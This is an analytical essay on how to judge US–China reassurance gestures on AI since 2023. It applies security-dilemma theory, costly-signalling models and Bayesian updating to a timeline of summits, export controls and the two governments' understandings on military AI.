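# Judging US–China reassurance moves on AI since 2023

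## What reassurance means, and where US–China dealings on AI stood in 2023

In international relations, reassurance is an attempt by one state to convince a rival that it has no aggressive intentions. The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government sees the other's progress as a possible threat. Since November 2023, officials of the two countries have attended the same AI safety summit, held government talks on AI, declared that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, suspended export controls they had imposed on each other, and agreed to a standing dialogue. Some of these steps may have been reassurance, while others may have been trade bargains or non-binding statements. The theory for telling them apart is fairly old, and political scientists developed most of it by studying navies and nuclear missiles.

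### The security dilemma

Much of what a government does to make its own country safer makes other countries less safe, whether or not it intends to. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which gives only burglars a reason to object. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they overlooked a fact Germans knew well, that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of British ships.

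In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI often run on the same systems, and that an inspector who tried to separate them would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. A foreign analyst can therefore learn something about capability from a new data centre but, unlike with a battleship, very little about purpose. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that once policymakers think of AI as a race, they start to read even the other side's precautionary measures as offensive.

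Uncertainty about what the rival wants drives the dilemma. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, follow a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd that sorts states into two types. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Each state knows its own type but has to guess its rival's. A benign state's payoff is 2 if both sides hold back, 1 if it arms while the rival holds back, 0 if both arm, and −1 if it alone holds back. A hostile state instead gets 1 if both hold back and 2 if it arms while the rival holds back, so in a single round it always does better by arming.

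The benign state's choice depends on the probability, *t*, that it assigns to the rival also being benign. Suppose that a benign rival would hold back. Restraint is then worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, while arming is worth *t*, so restraint is the better choice only when *t* is above one half. Two benign governments that each put the chance at 40% will both arm and score 0, though each would have scored 2 if both had held back.

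The threshold rises with the loss from holding back alone. If that loss is −5 instead of −1, restraint is the better choice only when *t* is above five-sixths. Jervis makes the same point without numbers. He argues that fear of being exploited is the strongest force in the dilemma, and that a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People now disagree in much the same way about how much a lead in AI is worth.

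### What counts as reassurance

Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, defines reassurance as a strategy of persuading another state that one has no aggressive intentions towards it. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, summarises the message as "I mean you no harm." For Lebow and Stein, the most striking example is Egyptian president Anwar el-Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977 to address the Israeli parliament, four years after Egypt and Israel had fought a war.

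Deterrence works by threatening to hurt someone if they take a certain action. It also contains a promise not to hurt them if they refrain, since a threat has no force over someone who expects the punishment either way. Knopf traces this point to the strategist Thomas Schelling, for whom "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. But the promise is conditional, and the speaker still wants to look dangerous. Reassurance has no such condition. It also differs from a promise to defend an ally, which officials call reassurance too, and which may well alarm the ally's enemy.

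An act reassures to the extent that a government with bad intentions would have been less willing to do it, usually because of what it would have had to give up. A bargain need not reassure, because each side gives up something for what it values more, and a hostile government can do that as readily as a friendly one. Nor does cooperation for profit necessarily reassure, since a country that sells goods to a rival earns the money whatever its long-term plans, and the sale by itself is little evidence of those plans.

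In practice one act can be several of these things at once. Pauly notes that offering a reward may also show that a side prefers a deal to a fight. In August 2013 the United States offered to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium, and the offer helped speed up the secret talks that led to the nuclear agreement of 2015. So a step that was part of a trade deal can still count as reassurance, but only to the extent that the trade does not explain it.

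Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that gestures of restraint can reassure much. They argue that such a gesture is either so safe that a hostile state would make it too, or so risky that a benign one would not dare. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, answers that reassurance is possible whenever trustworthy states will run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. When Yoder and Haynes tested his model in a laboratory, cooperative moves built trust as the theory predicts, but much less strongly, and players who began with little trust found it much harder to reach cooperation. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the last result is discouraging for the United States and China, which began with very little trust.

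Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, adds that the Cold War powers had advantages that Washington and Beijing lack. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached rough military parity, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and both saw Mao's China as a possible threat.

### What the two governments might reassure each other about

The largest worry is decisive military advantage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a common belief in Washington that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work, will gain a lead that may be permanent. He thinks this belief is mistaken and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is also sceptical and argues that AGI would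 not make a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable or provide a perfect defence against missiles.

Karl Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain a permanent lead might attack the rival's laboratories or data centres first. Each side therefore has an interest in showing that it is not seeking such a lead, or would not use it to dictate terms. Mueller also cautions that China's leaders may be content to let the Americans make advances first, then copy and apply them faster.

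A second subject is the use of force by machines. Software can choose targets and recommend strikes faster than staff officers can, and commanders on either side may be tempted to let it decide, if only because they suspect the enemy of doing so. Xiao warns that a malfunction in an AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that the speed of such systems leaves little time to tell the difference. A government could want evidence that people on the other side still control the use of force, above all of nuclear weapons.

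Catastrophic risk is a further concern, meaning harm too large to stay within one country, such as an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that competition already pushes companies to skimp on safety and security. Restraint by one country does little to reduce this risk if the other's laboratories carry on. Each government therefore has reason to ask whether the other takes these dangers seriously or talks about them to slow its competitor down.

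The fourth worry has so far been mainly Chinese. Officials in Beijing suspect that the real purpose of American technology controls is to hold China's economy down. Freeman reports that China sees American strategy as a threat to its economic security and sovereignty. Graylin, who accepts that some controls serve real security needs, says that a policy once presented as a "small yard" with a "high fence" now covers chips, the machines and software used to make them, chemicals and AI models. Americans have since developed a similar fear, because their factories depend on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

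Both sides worry about broken agreements. Freeman notes that Beijing may hesitate to invest in diplomacy that President Trump could overturn by changing his mind. Freeman also notes that China has often disregarded existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and left military hotlines unanswered in crises. Sincere leaders would still face part of this problem because, as Jervis observes, no government can bind its successors.

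### The starting position in 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published rules meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips linked together. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sold two chips that exceeded both, the A100 and the H100. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links.

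The rules restricted more than finished chips. They also covered supplies for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for factories making advanced processors and memory, and American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such factories. Many chips made outside the United States with American technology fell under the rules too. For most Chinese applicants, the default was to refuse a licence.

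BIS justified the rules by saying that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to carry out surveillance that violated human rights. Three weeks before the rules appeared, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider aim in a speech. He said the United States had once been satisfied to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now needed as large a lead as possible.

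Chinese officials believed the wider aim was the real one. A foreign ministry spokeswoman accused Washington of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in March 2023 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of Western "containment, encirclement and suppression" led by the United States.

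Both readings survived because a chip sold to a Chinese internet company can also run military work. A government concerned only with weapons might have written these rules, and so might one that wanted to slow China's whole economy. Pauly observes that sanctions generally hurt until someone lifts them, and that the target often cannot tell whether the other side means to lift them at all. This applies to the October rules, which named no Chinese concession that would end them. American officials could draw their own conclusions about China from a 2017 state plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces.

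The two governments had no regular dialogue on AI and almost no other official setting in which to discuss it. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The US secretary of state delayed a February 2023 visit to China until June after a Chinese balloon flew over American territory. That August the two commerce ministries set up an exchange of information on export controls, in which the American side offered to explain its rules but declined to negotiate them. Both countries had endorsed general principles on AI at the G20, the group of large economies, in 2019, and scholars from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington had been meeting privately on AI and security since that year.

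Meanwhile, both countries tightened their export restrictions. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, in August 2023. On 17 October, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, BIS rewrote its thresholds and stopped sales of the A800.

### The acts from November 2023 to November 2026

Hostile steps belong in the record along with friendly ones, because a truce can be understood only alongside the measures it suspends. In autumn 2025, for example, Washington extended its chip restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and the two sides then suspended their new export restrictions for a year, according to Euro2day's *Η Κίνα είναι πλέον ισότιμος ανταγωνιστής των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek version of a Financial Times report.

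The main evidence for the latest move, an understanding on military AI, is the account of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) dates the Trump–Xi meeting to 19 November 2026. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Commerce Department had tightened chip controls again three days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

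| Date | Act |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | China attends the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and joins its declaration |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
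| 2–3 December 2024 | The US tightens chip controls; China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | China requires licences for exports of several rare earths; the US does the same for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit its earlier limits |
| 12 May 2025 | The two governments announce a trade truce in Geneva |
| July 2025 | The US government says it will license H20 sales to China |
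| 29 September 2025 | BIS extends its restrictions to firms at least 50% owned by listed ones (the Affiliates Rule) |
| 9 October 2025 | China announces much broader controls on rare earths |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi, meeting in Busan, South Korea, agree to suspend the new export controls for a year |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese buyers |
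| 25 September 2026 | After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US announces an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department further restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, agree, on Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI |

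## How to judge whether a move cost the sender anything

Almost any of the friendly moves since 2023 could have come from a government that wanted to calm its rival, or from a dishonest one that wanted to keep the rival quiet while it built up its strength. The best guide to which it was is how much the dishonest government would lose by making the move. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an honest sender may lose nothing by sending a credible signal, since what counts is the loss to a dishonest one. Nobody can observe that hypothetical dishonest government, so judging a move means working out, as specifically as possible, what it would have gained and lost.

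### The procedure

Suppose a government announces that it will test its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and pass the results to its main rival.

1. Name the sender and the hidden fact at issue. The sender here is a government. The companies that build the models are separate actors, and *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that their motives may diverge from those of the state they are based in. The hidden fact is the sender's type, here whether it would keep to restraint or exploit the other side's. Evidence that a government takes safety seriously bears on a different fact, since a hostile government may be careful too.

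2. Describe the act apart from the words around it. Leave out the preamble about shared responsibility and see what remains, such as which models the government will test, who runs the tests, and what documents change hands and when. If no documents change hands, the act consists of an announcement.

3. Ask what a hostile sender would have done in the same position. It would probably test its models anyway, because a model that misbehaves is dangerous to its owner first. It would be far less willing to hand over results that reveal what its models could do for a weapons programme. The testing is therefore poor evidence of intentions, and the handover is better evidence.

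4. Price the act in money, capability, freedom of action, and standing at home and abroad. Tests take staff and computing time. The handover teaches the rival something, and a promise to share every result limits what the government can later build in secret. Hawks at home may call it weakness, and allies may ask why the rival sees the results before they do. Some of these prices are much higher for a hostile government, since one with no secret programme loses little by openness.

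5. Subtract what the sender gained. It may get the rival's results in exchange, safer products, and credit with third countries. If these are worth more than the price, a hostile government would have made the same announcement.

6. Check whether the sender could recover the price. The rival cannot unlearn a test result, so that part stays paid. A promise to go on sharing results can lapse next year, at the cost of some embarrassment.

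Working out what a hostile sender would do is the hardest part, because that depends on how strong it is. Yoder argues that a state has a reason to reassure a distrustful rival only if the rival could protect itself in ways that hurt that state. Washington can withhold chips and Beijing can withhold rare earths, so each has something to gain by looking harmless. A hostile state that expects to grow stronger has the most to gain, since it can cooperate now, avoid opposition, and press its demands later. American observers found China's cooperation in the early 2000s so hard to interpret because even a China with hostile aims would have gone along with American-led institutions while its economy was growing so fast.

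By the same reasoning, Chinese gestures on AI are harder to read than American ones while China is catching up. American conduct is also more revealing when the American lead is large, because a state with few constraints is more likely to do what it wants.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment that audiences will punish them for breaking, or sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of costly signal, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. CSET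 then looked for examples of all four in AI policy.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the price | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment | Later, in one payment or many | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
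| Reducible | At once | Yes: the sender can offset the price by acting as it said it would | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Real acts usually combine several kinds of costly signal. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that troop mobilisation, the standard example of a sunk cost, also ties hands because it raises the chance of winning if war comes. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for one such base in Europe.

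Installment costs have a weakness that sunk costs lack, because the sender may stop incurring them. A government that let its rival count the chips in its data centres would give away a little more information each month, and a successor could end the arrangement. On the day of signing, the rival should count only the installments it expects the sender to deliver. Quek therefore thinks some installment signals need a second device to hold the sender to them, such as a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break.

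The classification describes how a sender incurs a cost, but not whether that cost would deter a hostile sender. Some of the AI examples would do little to deter one. A government that plans to use AI in war has good reason to invest in models it can interpret, because it needs to trust its own weapons. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as a sunk cost, but a state might impose these to control what its citizens read. Accounting for chips looks like a stronger signal, since a government secretly using its chips for a military programme would stand to lose by it.

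The standard definition of a credible signal can also mislead. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes such a signal as a pledge whose sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. This fits tying hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. A sunk cost is informative only if a hostile government would have been less willing to bear it.

A threat with a low cost is not always more credible than one with no cost. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to rate, from 0 to 6, the credibility of one unnamed country's threat to go to war with another over territory, and he varied the kind and size of the cost. With sunk costs, the threat scored 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at a low cost and 4.27 at a high cost. Tied-hands and installment costs followed much the same pattern, with no significant gain from a low cost over none. Only reducible costs helped at every level,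 with scores of 3.11 at no cost, 4.04 at a low cost and 4.95 at a high cost.

Fearon had suspected something similar, reasoning that a half-hearted signal shows the sender was unwilling to send a full one. The experiment concerned threats, and the respondents were not officials, so it is only suggestive about reassurance. But it gives a reason to doubt that token sacrifices earn even a little trust.

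### When a price separates the two types

A government will make a reassurance move if the trust it expects to earn is worth more than the move costs. The move therefore distinguishes a benign sender from a hostile one only if it costs less than trust is worth to the benign sender and more than trust is worth to the hostile one. If the cost is below both values, both types make the move and the receiver learns nothing, and if it is above both, neither makes it.

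A hostile state may value trust as highly as a benign one, because it wants to be trusted so that it can take advantage. Kydd's model gets round this difficulty because the same act costs the two types different amounts, which we can calculate from the payoffs given earlier. A benign state scores 2 for mutual restraint and 1 for arming alone, and a hostile state scores the reverse.

The game has two rounds. Those payoffs apply in the second round, and in the first they are multiplied by *a*, the importance of the first issue relative to the second. As before, *t* is the probability that the rival is benign. Suppose benign states hold back in the first round and hostile ones arm, so each state's first move reveals its type. A state that holds back then earns the trust of a benign rival. That trust is worth 2 in the second round to either type, because a benign state gets 2 from mutual restraint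 and a hostile one gets 2 from exploiting a rival that holds back. The expected value of trust is therefore 2*t* for both types.

The price of holding back in the first round is different. A hostile state loses *a* whoever it faces, because it gets *a* instead of 2*a* against a benign rival and −*a* instead of 0 against a hostile one. A benign state also loses *a* against a hostile rival. Against a benign rival, however, it gains *a*, because it likes mutual restraint better than exploitation. Its expected cost is *a*(1 − *t*) − *at*, or *a*(1 − 2*t*). The move separates the types when

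*a*(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t* < *a*.

If each side puts the chance that the other is benign at 0.30, the first issue must be more than 0.6 times as important as the second, or hostile states will pretend to be benign. It must also be less than 1.5 times as important, or benign states will not take the risk. If each side puts the chance at 0.40, the range is 0.8 to 4. At 0.10, it is only 0.2 to 0.25. Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists in the model, however low the trust, but two very suspicious governments would have to choose its size more precisely than diplomacy usually allows.

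In their laboratory test of the model, Yoder and Haynes varied the stakes of the first round from 0.2 to 2 in games with 321 people. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85% of them. But benign players also cooperated less often as the stakes rose. Pairs of benign players ended up cooperating most often at intermediate stakes, and even with high initial trust they did so at most 54% of the time.

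The payoffs are invented, and states do not interact in two separate rounds. Power can also shift between rounds, which is directly relevant to the United States and China. If the hostile sender will be stronger by the second round, it can take more from a trusting rival, so trust is worth more to it than 2*t*. Only a larger sacrifice will then keep it from pretending to be benign, and a larger sacrifice also deters more of the benign senders.

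### The arithmetic of belief

Few real acts separate the types cleanly, and most only shift the odds. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let *p* be the receiver's belief, before the act, that the sender is benign. Let *b* be the probability that a benign sender would perform the act and *h* the probability that a hostile one would. After the act, the belief should be

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

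Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the sender is benign, then sees an easy act that a benign government would perform with probability 0.9 and a hostile one with probability 0.8. The receiver's belief that the sender is benign rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33. A costly act with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would raise it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72. The costly act is far better evidence, even though a benign government is less likely to perform it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio. That ratio is a little over 1 for the easy act and 6 for the costly one.

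| Act | Probability from a benign sender | Probability from a hostile sender | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the sender acts | Belief if the sender declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Costly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Costly enough to deter most benign senders | 0.15 | 0.02 | 7.5 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The last column gives one reason governments bother with easy acts. Going to a meeting that nearly everyone attends earns almost no trust, but staying away would reduce trust sharply. A government may therefore attend mainly to avoid that loss, so its attendance deserves the small credit in the top row.

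Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the exercise is useful mostly for showing which guesses matter. In the costly case, suppose a hostile government would perform the act with probability 0.3, not 0.1 as the analyst assumed. Belief that the government is benign then rises only to 0.46. An error of the same size about the benign government, with a true figure of 0.4 instead of 0.6, still lets belief rise to 0.63. It is therefore more useful to think through what a hostile government would do than to dwell on how good the act looks.

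Several weak signals can add up, but only if they are independent. Five easy acts would raise belief from 0.30 to about 0.44 if each reflected a separate decision. If all five came from one calculation, for example that a calm year would be good for trade, they count as one piece of evidence and should raise belief only to about 0.33. This problem has come up repeatedly since 2023 because summits tend to produce several announcements at once.

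### Sales, swaps and domestic motives

A government that lets its companies sell advanced chips to a rival may give up some military advantage, but the sales also bring in revenue, and the government may hope they keep the rival dependent on foreign suppliers. People often count such sales as a sacrifice even when they are profitable. Yoder argues that trade and arms control agreements are credible signals only if they favour the receiver, since otherwise a hostile sender would sign them for its own relative gain. A profitable chip sale would have difficulty meeting that standard.

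Swaps are easily mistaken for gifts. When two governments suspend sanctions on each other on the same day, each gets relief in return, so the net cost of its concession is what it gave up minus that relief. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* draws on Colin Camerer's model of gift-giving, in which two parties have one chance to signal before deciding whether to become partners. A gift distinguishes the better type from the worse only if it is above a certain size, and the worse type gives nothing. A concession that the other side has fully compensated falls below any such threshold. A swap may still offer a little reassurance if one side delivers first, because that side risks being cheated until the other delivers.

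Domestic motives cause the third kind of error. A government may regulate its AI companies because voters fear for their jobs, or loosen an export rule because a manufacturer lobbied for it, and foreign observers may mistake either for a message to them. The first question is whether the government would have done the same if the rival did not exist. If so, the act is not evidence of how it means to treat the rival, unless the same preferences drive its policy at home and abroad. Western governments thought this was true of Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union, so they took his release of dissidents as a sign that he could be trusted abroad.

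Yoder shows that uncertainty about motives also makes unfriendly acts harder to interpret. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. American officials should worry a good deal about some of these motives and very little about others. A hostile sender has good reason to attribute its unfriendly acts to motives that the receiver cares little about, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. A claim that a chip restriction or mineral embargo serves a narrow purpose therefore needs to be checked against the scope of the measure.

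### Whether words alone can inform

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the sender the same whether or not it is sincere. By the argument so far, it should have a likelihood ratio of about 1, which would make much of the diplomatic record on AI worthless as evidence. Some scholars think this conclusion goes too far.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) discusses a private German message to Russia in Bismarck's time. Germany said that it could not guarantee its neutrality in a war that threatened Austria, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Bismarck thought this created a new situation between the two countries. The message was secret, so Germany had staked no reputation at home, and it had spent nothing. According to most theories, such a message should not have changed anyone's beliefs.

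Germany's message about Austria could be believed partly because it was unwelcome. Sending it risked Germany's friendship with Russia, and a Germany that did not care about Austria would have had little reason to take that risk. Trager (2024) makes a related argument in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* about negotiations over several issues at once. As Yoder explains the model, a state that says one issue matters more to it than another gives up its chance of winning concessions on the lesser issue, which makes the statement believable. In the 1960s, the United States let it be known that it would not fight for Czechoslovakia, which helped convince the Soviet Union that it would fight for Berlin.

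But both examples involve threats, and reassurance reverses the incentives. The receiver wants to hear that the sender is harmless, and a hostile sender is glad to say so. Trager accepts that in very adversarial settings even threats sometimes fail to change beliefs unless they carry a direct cost. Yoder and Haynes mention Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay's model of the security dilemma, in which states can only talk. Its results favour the offensive realists.

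In Quek's sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible, close to what he had found in earlier studies. This shows that many people believe costless statements, but not whether they are right to.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, argues that leaders who intend to cooperate can reveal this simply by announcing it, if competition forces companies to make expensive adjustments in expectation of that cooperation. This might work because a leader who then broke the promise would leave those companies with wasted investments. The argument suggests checking whether companies spent money because they believed an announced opening in AI trade.

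A joint statement on AI should start with a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that a hostile government would be about as likely to sign it as a sincere one. The ratio should be higher if the statement contains something a hostile government would have left out, such as an admission that one of its own systems had failed, or a definition precise enough for others to catch it cheating. It should also be higher if breaking the statement would seriously harm the government that broke it. Most diplomatic language meets neither condition, because negotiators remove whatever either side finds uncomfortable.

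### Why honest governments often decline to pay

Yoder argues that when a government does not send a costly signal that would bring trust, there is usually an innocent explanation. A state that wants to look tough can often commit itself at no cost by making a public threat that it fully intends to carry out. He finds hardly any equivalent for a state that wants to look peaceful. Reducing forces, passing up easy expansion and choosing defensive weapons over more efficient offensive ones all leave the sender weaker against third parties, and sometimes against the receiver. Lopsided trade dependence exposes it to pressure.

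Promises of restraint also do little to bind the leaders who make them. Voters tend to punish leaders who look weak, and a leader who breaks a promise of restraint may look strong. In experiments, leaders suffer less politically for breaking an assurance than for failing to carry out a threat, and in some studies they don't suffer at all. Allies could punish the sender, but only if they wanted the restraint. If an American president promised Beijing a concession on AI and then withdrew it, Congress would show little anger, and the Japanese government would probably be relieved.

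An honest state may also do little because it can free-ride. A country may share its rival's goals for the international order and still leave the rival to pay for them. Britain faced this problem in the late nineteenth century, when it could not tell whether a protectionist United States would eventually support open trade. In AI, a government could want international safety research to succeed and still leave most of the spending to others.

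The absence of a sacrifice is weak evidence of hostility. In the bottom row of the table, only 15% of benign governments would perform the act, so if the sender declines, the receiver's belief that it is benign falls from 0.30 to 0.27. A move that fails the cost test likewise leaves that belief roughly unchanged.

If honest governments send only small signals, hostile ones can also pretend to be cooperative more easily, because they need to copy only those. Yoder suggests that the receiver keep some limited restrictions in place whatever the sender does. A hostile government then gains less by pretending, because it will meet some opposition anyway, which makes cooperative moves a little more informative. By this argument, an American chip control that no Chinese gesture could remove might make Chinese gestures easier to believe, but it would also give Beijing less reason to make them.

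## How to judge the way the other side received a move

A sender can make a large sacrifice and still reassure nobody. The size of the sacrifice determines how far a careful receiver should change its mind, but the actual receivers are officials in a rival capital, who may overlook the move or attribute it to another motive. After assessing the sacrifice, an analyst therefore has to find out how those officials interpreted the move, mostly from evidence they had reasons to shape or conceal.

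### Why a costly move can fail

Restraint is easy to overlook because undeployed weapons don't make news. Freeman suggests that Washington could refrain from expanding missile defences in the Indo-Pacific and should tell Beijing it means this as a gesture. Washington would need to explain a decision not to build a military AI system in the same way, and Beijing could not easily verify that decision.

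A receiver that notices a move may still interpret it to fit what it already believes. For example, a government that believes the other side is hostile may not recognise a friendly act as friendly. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that people tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in their theory. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour for their suit. People needed a longer look to recognise the odd cards, and sometimes took them for normal ones. Once they had settled on an answer and seen a little evidence for it, almost nothing changed their minds.

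Jervis thought such resistance could be rational. Someone who believes a government is aggressive has good reason to suspect its gestures, since an aggressive government may be trying to deceive. He pointed out that Winston Churchill, who turned out to be right about the Nazis, fitted each of their actions to his own theory just as Neville Chamberlain did, and was no more open to contrary evidence. Even so, Jervis thought officials err more often by clinging to a view than by giving one up too soon.

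Two receivers can both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same act and end up further apart. Suppose a dove, who favours conciliation, starts out 60% confident that the sender is benign, and a hawk starts at 10%. Both think a benign government would perform the act with probability 0.6. The dove thinks a hostile government would do so with probability only 0.1, and so becomes 90% confident. The hawk suspects a trick, puts that probability at 0.5, and ends at about 12%. The gap between them has grown from 50 points to 78. If the hawk had accepted the dove's figure of 0.1, the hawk would have ended at 40%.

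The disagreement therefore depends on the hawk's figure of 0.5. Past deception may justify it, or the hawk may have chosen it to avoid being persuaded, and we can't tell which from the hawk's reaction alone. No act will change the mind of a receiver that is already certain the sender is hostile, which is why Yoder makes uncertainty about the sender's goals a necessary condition for reassurance.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, found the same divergence among real people in two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the costly signals drove opinion further apart. The researchers attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting information that suits one's wider beliefs and dismissing information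 that does not. However, the parties in Washington were already divided over the Iran agreement, and some respondents may have been following their politicians. Suspicion of China is common in both parties, so a Chinese gesture might divide Americans less because there are fewer doves to persuade.

Friendly acts also seem to count for less than unfriendly ones. In Kim's *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials react in the same way, a government that imposes a chip restriction and later lifts it will end up less trusted than if it had done nothing.

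Officials may not react as survey respondents do, but some evidence suggests that they read costly signals similarly. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested this with members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how the politicians judged another side's resolve, as they did for the public. Resolve is a willingness to fight, though, and Kim's result suggests that people are slower to believe in a willingness to make peace.

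### Evidence of reception, from strongest to weakest

The likelihood ratio works here too, but the hidden fact is now what the receiver believes. The ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the move reassured the receiver, divided by the probability of seeing it if the move did not.

A change in the receiver's conduct is the best evidence of how it received a move. A receiver that trusts the sender more has less need to protect itself, so the conduct that matters most is its protective measures. Washington's include controls on chips, and Beijing's include controls on rare earths and spending on a domestic chip industry. Warmer language is weak evidence if all of these measures stay in place.

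Even conduct can mislead. A government may relax a control because its own companies were losing money, and one that has become more trusting may still keep some restrictions as insurance. Changes in conduct can also take years. Some indicators move faster, but they reflect the whole relationship. Military hotlines, according to Freeman, are among the first things to suffer when Beijing is angry about Taiwan. Whether Beijing answers them is therefore a fair measure of the general state of relations but shows little about what it thinks of American AI.

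A reciprocal act ranks next. Freeman hopes for a "reassurance spiral", in which one country, usually the stronger, moves first and the other responds. But a receiver may respond only to keep a profitable exchange going, so the analyst has to assess the cost of the response in the same way as that of the original move. Acts that look alike can differ greatly in cost to the two sides. Freeman rates an American attempt to reach agreement on military uses of AI as high in cost, because it would reverse years of policy and expose the president to the charge of being soft on Xi, but rates Chinese participation in talks on guidelines for military AI as low. If Beijing answered the American attempt by joining such talks, its response would be less costly than the move it was answering.

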